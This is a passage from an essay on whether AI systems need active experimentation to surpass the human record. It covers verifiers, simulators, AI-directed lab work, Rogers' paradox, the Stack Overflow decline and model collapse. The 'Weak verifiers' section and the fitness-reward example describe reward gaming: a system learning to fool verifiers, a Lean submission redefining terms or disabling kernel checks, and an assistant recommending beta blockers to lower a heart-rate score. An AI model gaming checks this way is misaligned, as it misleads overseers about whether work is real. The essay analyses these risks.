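A more useful test is whether a copy of the source code could replace the thing. Whether Lean accepts a proof depends only on its code and the proof, so a model with enough time could do the check itself. Running Lean is much faster, but it gives the model no information the model couldn't have computed. No source code can replace the beaker in which the chemist mixes her resin, because nobody knows enough to write it. By this test, Lean and the rules of Go are calculating aids. The Erdős solutions then refute the ceiling claim for mathematics.

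In an apparent counterargument, Silver and Sutton say that a system trained only on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and that people moved past such ideas by making hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results. This is convincing for physics but doesn't apply to number theory, where Euclid could prove that there are infinitely many primes without observing anything.

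These results support the agent advantage more than the ceiling claim, however one classifies Lean. AlphaProof's own attempts determined which proofs it trained on, so it was an active learner even if it never interacted with the world. But being an active learner doesn't by itself make it better than a passive learner with the same resources. Only the Go experiment included a passive learner of the same design for comparison, and the mathematics systems also depended on pretraining to make a correct attempt likely enough to occur.

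### Weak verifiers

The verifier's accuracy limits how well the loop works, and small flaws matter most on hard problems. Suppose the verifier accepts one in every 1,000 wrong answers. If the system gets half its answers right, only about one accepted answer in 1,000 is wrong. If it gets one in 100,000 right, about 99 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong, and training on them teaches the system to fool the verifier.

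Numerical checks can accept false answers. For example, e raised to the power π√163 differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth, so a checker that tolerated an error of that size would accept the false claim that it is a whole number. HorizonMath, a set of unsolved problems that Adamczewski and Bloom discuss, accepts some formulas because they match a number to high precision, and its developers say that such answers remain conjectures until somebody proves them. Epoch AI removed two problems from another set, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, in July 2026 because their checking programs weren't reliable enough. Tests for ordinary software are often even weaker, and a program that only stores the expected answers to ten tests will pass all ten.

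Even in Lean, a submission could compile without proving the conjecture. It could redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, or switch off the kernel's checks. Epoch AI therefore runs submissions through a separate tool that compares every definition with a trusted copy and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel.

Lean also requires systems to do work that has little to do with finding the idea. An OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing. The formal version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. Low scores on Epoch AI's test may therefore understate what the models can do.

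Most questions outside mathematics have no comparable checker. A medical journal can't run a program that confirms a drug is safe. Having a human judge approve or reject the system's proposals makes human judgment a limit again, since Silver and Sutton point out that a system can't discover strategies its judges fail to appreciate.

### Simulators and known physics

A simulator can return the result of an experiment in seconds, but it doesn't get round this, because it is already source code and so belongs to the record by the replacement test. It encodes what people have measured and what they believe about the laws of nature in a form that a learner can query.

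Silver and Sutton treat simulators more generously. Their examples of reward "grounded" in the environment include readings from a materials simulator alongside measurements of carbon dioxide. Measurements of the atmosphere will capture behavior that nobody expected, but if the programmers of a resin simulator didn't know that moisture spoils a batch near the threshold, a million simulated batches won't reveal it. A system trained in the simulator may even find a recipe that works only because of the programmers' mistake.

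Within those limits, a simulator can still take a learner beyond what humans have achieved, because people haven't worked out everything that follows from the physics they know. Silver and Sutton acknowledge, however, that systems trained in simulators mastered closed problems with precisely defined rewards but didn't carry that success over to open-ended problems in the real world.

The Navier–Stokes proof has the same limit, although no simulator was involved. The agents proved that the equations allow an infinite speed. But the equations treat a fluid as perfectly continuous, while real water consists of molecules and can't move infinitely fast. Someone would have to measure what water does as it approaches the conditions in the proof.

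## Where new measurements are needed and who must make them

Silver and Sutton expect AI systems to do more and more of this measuring. They argue that developers have already trained on most of the human text that can improve a strong model, or soon will. Human text also doesn't contain the theorems and drugs that nobody has found yet. In their "era of experience", an agent would act, observe the results and retain what it learned for months or years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation.

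The agent's reward would come from the consequences of its actions, whereas developers now often rely on someone's opinion of an action before it is taken. For example, an expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, or a user can bake the cake and report how it tasted. Silver and Sutton call the user's report "grounded", even though it is also a human opinion, because it results from following the recipe. For a vaguer goal, such as getting fitter, a network would combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward and adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied.

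This doesn't remove the problem of weak verifiers. Resting heart rate falls as people get fitter, but beta blockers lower it too, so an assistant rewarded for a low heart rate might learn to recommend them.

### Leaving the beliefs of an earlier age

Silver and Sutton extend their example of a system trained on ancient beliefs about spirits to modern times. A system trained 300 years ago would have reasoned in terms of Newton's mechanics, and one trained 50 years ago in terms of quantum mechanics. They claim that each of these steps also required contact with the real world, and that a system without that contact becomes an echo chamber for what people already believe.

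The history is more mixed. Johannes Kepler gave up circular orbits because his best one missed Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. Tycho had been dead for eight years when Kepler published the result in 1609. Kepler needed new measurements but didn't have to make them himself. Einstein needed even less, since his theory accounted for a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers already knew about. Those observations fit his theory better than Newton's, but nobody could know that until someone had worked out what his theory predicted.

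Sutton has since sharpened the criticism of language models. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* links the essay to his 2019 "bitter lesson", that machines which learn with huge amounts of computation eventually beat those that rely on human intuition. Sutton objects that language models, which seem to confirm that lesson, also depend on human knowledge in the form of text. According to *The Bitter Lesson and the Era of Experience*, by the blogger erin-1919, he also objects that the models learn what people say instead of which actions work, and that predicting the next word isn't a real goal because it changes nothing in the world.

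Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied in 2025 that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run within hours, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill, and Karpathy regards pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution. Dwarkesh, who had interviewed Sutton, compared human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but made it possible for civilisation to build solar panels. Both replies defend pretraining as a starting point, but they give little reason to doubt Sutton's view of how a system would go further.

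Silver is betting that pretraining isn't needed even as a starting point. Huang and Lin, whose firm is investing in his new company, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company aims to build a system that discovers everything through its own experience, from motor skills upwards, without pretraining. Such a system would need another source for the structure that made the 20-step puzzle manageable.

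### When more reading can't help

Bayes' rule gives the condition under which the record can't decide a question. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E,

P(H₁|E)/P(H₂|E) = P(H₁)/P(H₂) × P(E|H₁)/P(E|H₂)

The left side is the odds after seeing the evidence, and the first ratio on the right is the odds before. The last ratio compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis.

Suppose some of the chemist's batches fail, and she suspects either damp air or cold. In her laboratory the cold days are always damp, so both explanations predict everything in her notebook equally well. The likelihood ratio is 1, and a reader who starts at even odds stays there after a thousand pages. On the next cold day, she dries the air. The batch should set with probability 0.9 if damp was the cause and 0.1 if cold was. It sets, and the odds move to 9 to 1 in favor of damp. A second independent success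 would make them 81 to 1.

Few real disputes are this simple. Two hypotheses that seem equally well supported may turn out not to be once someone works out their consequences, as with Mercury. A reader may also know from other books that damp ruins many resins, which changes how likely each hypothesis is at the start.

### Observing, intervening and choosing

When the ceiling claim calls for new data from acting in the world, it runs together three requirements:

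- New observations: somebody records what happens.
- New interventions: somebody changes something and records the result.
- Interventions chosen by the learner: the system that will learn from the result decides what to change.

New observations are enough to solve the chemist's puzzle if a colleague in the tropics keeps records, because warm, damp days there would separate the effects of damp and cold. If every laboratory has the same weather, somebody has to run a test by drying the air. The learner has to choose that test itself only if nobody else would think of it.

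The choice of measurement still matters, because the same measurement can teach one learner far more than another. The drying test gives a learner at even odds about 0.53 bits of information on average, where one bit is the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. It gives a learner already at 99 to 1 about 0.025 bits, roughly a twentieth as much. People who choose experiments to settle their own doubts may therefore produce data that teach a model very little. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, similarly notes in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) that conventional research still determines which data biologists collect on a large scale, and that nobody has optimised the sampling to improve models.

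A model can choose experiments well only if it can identify where its predictions are unreliable. The models in SciPredict were no more accurate when their confidence was high, so they would have been poor at choosing which experiment to run next.

### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting constantly needs new observations but hardly any intervention. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Remi Lam and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network called GraphCast on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. GraphCast uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, and repeats this until it reaches ten days. It beat the leading physics-based forecast on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures and produced a forecast in under a minute. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produced the physics-based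 forecast, has run its own AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025.

GraphCast learned to forecast the weather without intervening in it. But however much past data it trains on, it still needs today's weather to forecast next week's. If small errors in the starting state double every two days, they grow 32-fold in ten days, so the forecast depends on new readings from satellites, balloons and ground stations. Most of these readings arrive on a schedule that doesn't depend on what the forecaster is unsure about. Choosing where to measure helps somewhat. For example, US government aircraft drop instruments around hurricanes where an extra reading is likely to improve the forecast.

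The old record also limits how well the AI models predict extremes. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that the physics-based model still did better on record heat, cold and wind, and that the AI models tended to underestimate events more extreme than those they had trained on. The physics-based model uses equations that hold outside the range of past weather, and people established those equations partly by experiment. GraphCast free-rides on those experiments too, because the 39 years of weather data it trained on came from a physics model that filled the gaps between observations.

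Some questions about the weather do require an intervention, such as what would happen if someone sprayed sulphur into the stratosphere every year. Ordinary records don't show this, but the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo provided part of the answer by putting sulphur there.

### Experiments that AI systems have directed

Laboratory robots can now run long series of experiments without a person choosing each step, but their software can misinterpret even plentiful measurements, as it did in an early case at the A-Lab in Berkeley. In 2023 the lab's developers reported that its robots had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. In about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the robots had probably made a disordered version of a known compound.

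OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs automated laboratories, described a fuller loop in early 2026. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. After six rounds and about 36,000 mixtures, the protein cost 40 per cent less to make than with the best earlier recipe. People prepared and loaded the reagents, and the work covered one test protein. A better comparison than the earlier recipe would be an ordinary optimisation program given the same number of trials. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much GPT-5's choices contributed.

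Google's AI co-scientist (2025), a group of cooperating agents built on Gemini, proposes hypotheses and leaves the testing to people. Gary Peltz, who studies liver scarring at Stanford, compared the drug targets it suggested with his own. Drugs aimed at two of its three targets reduced scarring in laboratory-grown tissue, while drugs aimed at his two did not. Such direct comparisons are rare, but five targets are far too few to show whether the system or the scientist chooses better.

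In its best-known test, the co-scientist took two days to suggest that certain genetic parasites spread between species of bacteria by taking tails from several viruses. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had reached the same conclusion after years of work but had not yet published it. However, the system had a 2023 paper from the group that already described the parasites taking viral tails, so the remaining step was much smaller than a decade's work.

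Anthropic's work on protein design involved a larger physical test, in which two outside laboratories tested proteins that Claude had designed to bind to 15 targets. Enterprise DNA's company blog (2026) reports 354 confirmed hits from 1,320 designs, or 27 per cent, with at least one hit for 14 of the targets. It compares this with a typical rate of 10 to 15 per cent, but that is a weak control because some targets are much easier than others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* adds that the findings are Anthropic's own and have not had outside peer review.

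The best control comes from work on phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used the Evo models, passive learners trained on DNA sequences, to write complete phage genomes. According to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, the designed phages overcame strains of *E. coli* that had evolved resistance to the natural phage the designs were based on, which a comparable mixture of natural phages couldn't do. People still had to build and screen the candidates. As genomes get longer, the number of designs they must test rises far faster than the computation needed to generate them, so building and screening is now the main obstacle.

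### The enzyme that two groups found

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in phages. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the discovery as made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Its gene sits next to a partner gene and a row of regularly spaced repeats. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing, also has a row of repeats, which bacteria copy into short RNAs that direct a cutting enzyme to its target.

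Claude found the pattern in sequences that other people had collected. About 950 agents searched a database for 21 hours, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*. They identified more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, selected about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20. The scientists had asked for unknown partner genes next to the enzymes and hadn't mentioned repeats, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*. One agent loaded a stretch of DNA as plain text and noticed that the same short sequence kept repeating.

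People did all the laboratory work and found that cells copy the row of repeats into short RNAs. Published measurements on one phage also found these RNAs, which made up as much as 8 per cent of all RNA copied from the phage's DNA fifteen minutes after infection. So the repeats probably do something, but the resemblance to CRISPR is loose. The gaps between repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR, and the genes for CRISPR's cutting enzymes are missing. When Anthropic made the announcement, nobody had shown that the reverse transcriptase was active.

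In mid-October, Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reported that the purpose of the system was still unknown. The RNAs may guide the enzyme, or they may do something unrelated. As long as both hypotheses predict the same sequences and RNAs, searching the database further won't show which is right. To find the system's purpose, someone has to intervene, for instance by deleting the repeats from a phage and checking whether it still infects bacteria.

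The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had been studying the same systems for four years. He came across the enzymes in 2022, in unusually large viruses called jumbo phages, and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His group noticed the repeats more than a year before the announcement. They hadn't published this, but they had shared drafts and data with Claude while using it for their work. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them.

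At least three explanations are possible: Claude found the repeats independently, Mestre's text somehow reached its training data, or people who knew about such systems steered the search. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Mestre told CNN he can't show Anthropic took his work and considers steering the more plausible of the last two. People could have steered the search without meaning to. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas, points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, says that many people in the field knew about these systems.

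Mestre was struck that Claude had retrieved data from the same 2022 experiment on viral RNA that his group had analysed a year before. This is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because the overlap would be fairly likely even if Claude had found the repeats independently. Anyone who found them would want to know whether cells copy them into RNA and would look for existing data. Mapmakers used to catch copyists by adding a street that didn't exist. Similarly, a mistake from Mestre's drafts that turned up in Claude's report would be strong evidence of copying, because two groups are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

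Anthropic could narrow the possibilities by publishing its exact prompts. It gave the agents five example enzymes, and if one of them came from a jumbo phage, the search began close to the answer. Anthropic could also give the same task to a model whose training data ended before Mestre's group first shared the repeats. If that model found them, a leak wouldn't be needed to explain the result.

If Mestre's account is correct, the discovery doesn't count against the ceiling claim, because a person had already noticed the repeats, even though they weren't in the published record. Even if nobody had noticed them, Claude would have found an overlooked pattern in data that other people had paid to collect, similar to what Swanson did with fish oil.

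### Whether people can run the experiments

Human scientists did the bench work that followed from Claude's report. If people can always do this work, a model never has to interact with the world directly, and even if the ceiling claim is true, it gives no reason to build machines that do.

Bayes' rule supports this reply, since the result shifts the odds by the same amount no matter who dries the air. But the reply doesn't show that passive learning is enough. A model that picks the experiment and learns from the result is choosing its own data, which makes it an active learner even if people carry out the experiment. It stays passive only if people decide what to test and the model reads about it afterwards.

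How much it slows the model down to have a person run its experiments depends on the experiment. The chemist's halving search takes ten nights at one batch a night. If she runs k batches side by side, spaced evenly across the remaining range, each night's results narrow the range by a factor of k + 1.

| Batches per night | Nights needed | Total batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
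| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

A model that chose the doses one at a time would take seconds to choose them and need ten nights to get the results, so having a person mix the batches would add almost no time. If 1,023 batches were run at once, the model would have nothing to choose between rounds. Relying on people becomes a serious obstacle when trials are quick and each depends on the last. A machine can run 3,600 one-second trials in an hour, but if a person spent five minutes on each, they would take 300 hours, more than seven working weeks.

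This may be one reason why most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where checking is relatively fast, such as mathematics, a pattern that Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes. Faster thinking helps less when the laboratory work is slow. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude turned raw chemical measurements into a report in under 25 minutes, a job that takes a chemist 30 minutes to an hour. According to The Next Web, the contract laboratory's own report had arrived four days after the first measurement, so the analysis presumably accounted for little of the delay.

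Robots would remove some of the delay, but mainly for repetitive work. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots aren't close to managing the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. For an unfamiliar experiment, a student is probably still cheaper. Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests protein designs, wants to connect models directly to automated laboratories so that the models can learn from the measurements. That suits protein binders, where every test has much the same form.

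A person at the bench also notices things nobody asked about. If the chemist reports only "liquid" or "solid", the fact that the beaker was wet never reaches the model.

Choosing experiments is harder to delegate than carrying them out. A laboratory's progress depends on how many experiments it runs, how much it learns from each and how well it picks them. Better reasoning helps with the last two, but it can't replace an experiment whose result nobody knows how to calculate. Researchers learn which experiments are worth running largely by running some, and this judgment transfers poorly between fields. A model can learn part of it from text, but may need results from experiments it suggested to learn the rest. If it suggests thousands of experiments and people test a handful, human judgment again determines much of what it learns.

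Some waiting is unavoidable whether people or machines choose what to measure. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug needs real-world trials that can't finish overnight, and they suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI self-improvement. Replacing the doctors who run a trial with a machine would save hardly any time if the trial has to follow patients for five years.

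## Whether human exploration will keep supplying the record

The chemist at the bench learned most of her chemistry from teachers and books. *Cultural evolution with uncertain provision of learning resources* gives the simpler example of Pythagoras' theorem, which few people have proved but most can use to get the same correct answers as someone who has. The free-riding argument therefore seems too broad. If a language model gets no credit for what it learned from other people's exploration, then the chemist gets none for her education, and nearly all human knowledge counts as free-riding.

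The objection holds for individuals. One person can copy for a lifetime and do very well, so free-riding is not a defect unique to machines. But not everyone can do this, because someone has to discover what the others copy, such as which mushrooms are poisonous. The postponement claim therefore depends on how many people keep exploring once copying is easy.

### Explorers and copiers in a changing world

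Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, modelled a population in which some people explore, others copy, and the environment occasionally changes. Suppose the right behaviour, such as planting the crop that suits the current climate, is worth 10. Explorers lose 4 in discovering it, for a net gain of 6. Copiers avoid that loss by imitating a random member of the previous generation, so their average gain is 10 multiplied by the probability that the behaviour they copy is still right.

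If almost everyone explores and the environment changes once in ten generations, a copied behaviour is right 90 per cent of the time. Copiers then earn 9 and explorers earn 6, so more people start copying. But they increasingly copy other copiers, whose behaviour may date from before the last change, so copied behaviour is right less often. When it is right only 60 per cent of the time, copiers also earn 6, and nobody gains by switching.

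Everyone now nets 6, the same as when the whole population explored. This is Rogers' paradox, in which copying spreads because it benefits each person who takes it up, yet leaves the population no better off.

The model also gives the number of explorers who remain. Let p be their share of the population, u the chance of a change in each generation, and Q the average share of people who behave correctly. Then

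Q = p + (1 − p) · 0.6 and (1 − u) · Q = 0.6

If the environment changes once in ten generations, one person in six explores. If it changes once in a hundred, about one in 66 does. If it changes in more than 40 per cent of generations, copying is never worthwhile and everyone explores.

Exploration never dies out in this model, because exploring becomes worthwhile again when copied information goes out of date. A small number of explorers isn't a sign of trouble, since a slowly changing field needs very few. Making exploration easier would help everyone. If exploring reduced an explorer's payoff by 2 instead of 4, everyone would net 8, and the share of explorers would rise from one in six to four in nine (assuming a change every ten generations). Making copying easier would only attract more copiers until the advantage was gone.

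### Copying first and checking the result

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1995 that the paradox holds when the only benefit of copying is avoiding the need to explore. It disappears if copying also makes people's own exploration easier or more accurate. In *Critical Social Learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) proposed a simple strategy that does this, in which people copy first and explore only if the copied behaviour fails.

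If everyone follows this strategy, everyone ends up with the right behaviour. With a change every ten generations, copying works for 90 per cent of people and the other 10 per cent lose 4 by exploring, so the average payoff is 10 − 0.4 = 9.6. That is far better than the 6 they would get by exploring from the start, but it assumes that people can tell immediately, and without any loss, whether a copied behaviour works. If they noticed only half of the failures, the average would fall to about 8.7. If they noticed one failure in twenty, it would fall to about 3.3, so exploring from the start would be better.

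Luke Rendell and colleagues tested a wider range of strategies in a computer tournament, reported in *Science* in 2010. Each of the 104 entries controlled simulated individuals who could perform any of 100 behaviours, with payoffs that changed over time. In each round, an individual could try something new, observe others, or use a behaviour it already knew. The winning entry learned almost entirely by observing. Copying worked well because individuals mostly performed the best behaviour they knew, so observers saw behaviours that others had already filtered.

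But the entries that did best in competition tended to earn less when the whole population used them. A strategy that mostly copies does well among explorers and can displace them, which lowers the average payoff. As in Rogers' model, the best strategy for one learner can be a poor one for the population.

### Adding an AI system that copies everyone

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) extends the model to people who learn from an AI system that has learned from them. It simulates 1,000 agents in a world where the right behaviour has a 1 per cent chance of changing at each step. Exploring leads to the right behaviour about 63 per cent of the time, after allowing for the penalty on exploring. Agents with the right behaviour have a 93 per cent chance of surviving each step, compared with 85 per cent for the rest, and new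 agents inherit the survivors' way of learning. The AI system matches the whole population's mix of behaviours at each step, much as a pretrained model reproduces the average of its sources.

In a population of explorers alone, the measure of collective understanding of the world settled at 0.58. It stayed at 0.58 when agents could also copy an AI system without penalty, and when the system carried a lower penalty or was more reliable compared with copying a person. This result comes more from the model's logic than from anything about AI. As long as some agents explore and others copy, both groups must do equally well in the long run, and the system doesn't change how well explorers do.

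One remedy that Collins and colleagues tested was to make the AI system unavailable whenever exploring looked like the better choice. Agents relied on the system much less, but the population did no better. Another remedy let agents see the system's answer and explore if it was wrong. The population did improve, though less so in a world that changed very fast.

They also let the AI system explore for itself. If exploring took few resources and usually succeeded, the whole population benefited, whether or not people checked the system's answers. If it took few resources but usually failed, the system spread its mistakes, and the population did worse unless people checked.

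In another version of the simulation, each use of the AI system cut an agent's own success at exploring by a tenth. Even a population of agents who checked its answers then did worse than they would have without this loss of skill. They recovered when they could also copy other people, despite a larger penalty for doing so, because over time they switched to copying people, which didn't reduce their skill. The one-tenth cut is an assumption, so the simulation doesn't show how much skill real users lose.

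The simulated system also gives average answers, whereas a real model at a low temperature favours the most common answer. This helped the chess models play better than the people they imitated, but in Rogers' world it would help only while most people were right. If fewer than half of the population explored after the environment changed, the outdated behaviour would remain the most common, so the model would keep recommending it and people who relied on the model would never learn of the new one.

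### The fall in questions on Stack Overflow

In Rogers' model, anyone can watch an explorer and copy the result, but a programmer who fixes an obscure fault can keep the solution private by not writing about it. People could therefore keep exploring but stop publishing what they find. Stale copies wouldn't necessarily lead them to publish again, since publishing an answer mostly benefits others.

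The best-studied case is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these monthly counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
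| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, so the counts for recent months are still falling as more questions are deleted. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reported the July count in August, and by late October the count for July had fallen to 1,175.

The number of questions on Stack Overflow had almost halved before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't be the only cause of the decline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* points to video tutorials and to programming groups on Discord and Telegram, where asking a question was friendlier. Many users also blame moderators who closed questions quickly and were harsh with beginners. The site's moderators and contributors went on strike in 2023. *AI Didn’t Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) examines that conflict with the company.

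del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&amp;A platforms*, tried to isolate the effect of ChatGPT by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The others were mathematics sites, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Six months after its release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to these sites. A gradual decline doesn't explain such a sudden break, and the strike began only after the period they analysed.

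That comparison can't explain the rest of the collapse, because the four sites soon stopped being a useful control as capable models became available in Russia and China and improved at mathematics. Still, video tutorials and rude moderators seem unlikely to explain a 99 per cent fall in the remaining questions in under four years.

### Which questions disappeared

Losing 200,000 questions a month would do little harm if nearly all of them repeated old ones. Some evidence supports this. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, a study by Sharma and Li found that in the months after ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 per cent, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 per cent, or about 1,672 a month.

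However, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no drop in the share of posts that other users rated badly, and both experienced and less experienced users posted less. The lost posts therefore included good ones from the beginning.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, followed the site for three years after the release. They used an AI model to sort 54,600 Python programming questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33 to 6.7 per cent of the total, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 53.8 per cent. The decline in easier questions was concentrated in popular topics, where models have the most text to learn from.

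The number of questions has fallen sharply, although Han and colleagues conclude from percentages that complex knowledge persists. If the Python shares held for the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025, and basic ones from about 37,000 to 280. The early increase in new combinations can't have lasted, since the whole site now receives fewer questions in a month than that increase alone.

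Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, found that people who mostly answered questions posted fewer answers in the first year after ChatGPT's release. These users asked about as many questions as before, but more of their questions were about new and emerging topics.

Stack Overflow disputes that it is dying. In a statement reprinted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company argues that people still use its knowledge but now get it through AI assistants. That is a fair point about old answers, but it doesn't apply to software that comes out next year.

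Programming may be the field where this loss matters least. Programmers still run into faults, and a model can run code and read the error messages itself. There is no such substitute for a forum where patients compare the side effects of a new drug. If its members started asking chatbots instead of each other, their experiences could disappear from the public record, and more computation would not recover them.

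### How much human text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast that developers would use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. Its 2024 revision predicted that training sets would be as large as the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers trained models on more text than is efficient for their size.

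The revision put the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This wide uncertainty makes only a moderate difference to when the text would run out. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for its Llama 3 models in 2024, would reach 300 trillion in just over three years if it grew 2.5-fold each year. Ten times as much text would last only another two and a half years.

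The forecast assumes training sets keep growing at their earlier pace. Developers have since shifted much of their computation to reinforcement learning, which may delay the predicted date without adding any text. Villalobos and colleagues also mention ways to keep improving models after the limit, including training on model-written text, learning from fields with more data, and getting models to learn more from each example.

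Developers run out of text in this sense when they can't keep enlarging the training set at the same rate, which can happen while people are still making discoveries. The number of tokens also doesn't measure how much exploration the text records, because the thousandth page that repeats a resin's threshold adds tokens without recording anything new.

### Training on the output of earlier models

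Language models write more and more of the text on the web, and training on it can make later models worse. Suppose one medical article in a hundred mentions a rare side effect, and a model learns from 100 articles. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions it. If none does, the model won't write about the side effect, and a successor that trains only on this model's output can't learn it. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes this loss of rare cases as the early stage of "model collapse". In the late stage, the output as a whole becomes narrow and uniform.

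The outcome depends heavily on whether developers keep the original data. Suppose each model estimates an average from a set of measurements, then generates an equally large set of imitations scattered around its estimate. The scatter gives every new set an error with variance v. If each model sees only its predecessor's imitations, the errors add up, and the variance after G generations is Gv. If each model instead trains on the original measurements and all the imitations so far, the newest set is only one part in g of the data at generation g. Its error therefore adds only v/g², and the total stays below

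v · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = (π²/6) · v ≈ 1.645v

After ten generations, the variance is 10v without the original data and about 1.55v with it. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this limit on the variance to a wide class of statistical models. In the experiments in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), models also avoided collapse when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing it.

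*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this. It concludes that the harm generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. According to *Context Collapse*, as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. If one measurement in 1,000 is an imitation that is 5 units too high, the average is 0.005 too high, and collecting more data with the same mixture won't correct it. Improvement does stop, but at an error too small to matter for most purposes, and the error doesn't grow from one generation to the next. *Position* (2025) similarly distinguishes the share of real data from whether old data stays in the training set. But *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that some models collapse severely even when old data is kept as new data is added.

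For text, the practical lesson is to keep the human archive and mix new material into it. This preserves what people had already found, but a model can't learn from the archive what has changed since then. In Rogers' terms, an archive from 2026 is a perfectly preserved behaviour that becomes less likely to be right each year.

### When users report back

Chatbots also create new records of exploration. A programmer who asks for a fix, runs it and pastes in the next error message has done an experiment and written down the result. Each attempt responds to the one before, so the conversation counts as exploration even in the narrow sense. It also preserves failures that a published article would leave out.

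But users don't report every result. Suppose 100 people follow the same advice and it works for 80 of them. If a tenth of the satisfied users say so and half of the others complain, the log contains 8 successes and 10 failures. A model that estimated the failure rate directly from the log would put it at 56 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. Coding agents largely avoid this problem because the log shows whether the tests passed, whatever the user says. The results of diet advice may take years to appear, and the user may never mention them.

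A model also learns little from logs if everyone gets the same advice. A thousand users who try the same fix test it well, but they might discover something new if they tried different ones. Experiments by Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that a model would learn more from varied attempts. However, varying the advice would mean giving some users what the model rated second best, and in medicine that would be an experiment on patients who may not have agreed to it.

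If the company later trains the model on these results, the users' exploration becomes part of the model's own. The model is then partly an active learner, and in learning this way it is no longer free-riding in the original sense.

Most of this new record is private. Kim and colleagues note that nobody in the community checks these conversations or keeps them in a searchable archive, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the data belong to the companies that own the models. Stack Overflow is testing a public exchange where AI agents share and verify solutions, which could make some of the results public. Without such an exchange, a company with hundreds of millions of users could keep collecting new records of other people's trial and error, while a university that trains on public text would have to rely on ageing records.
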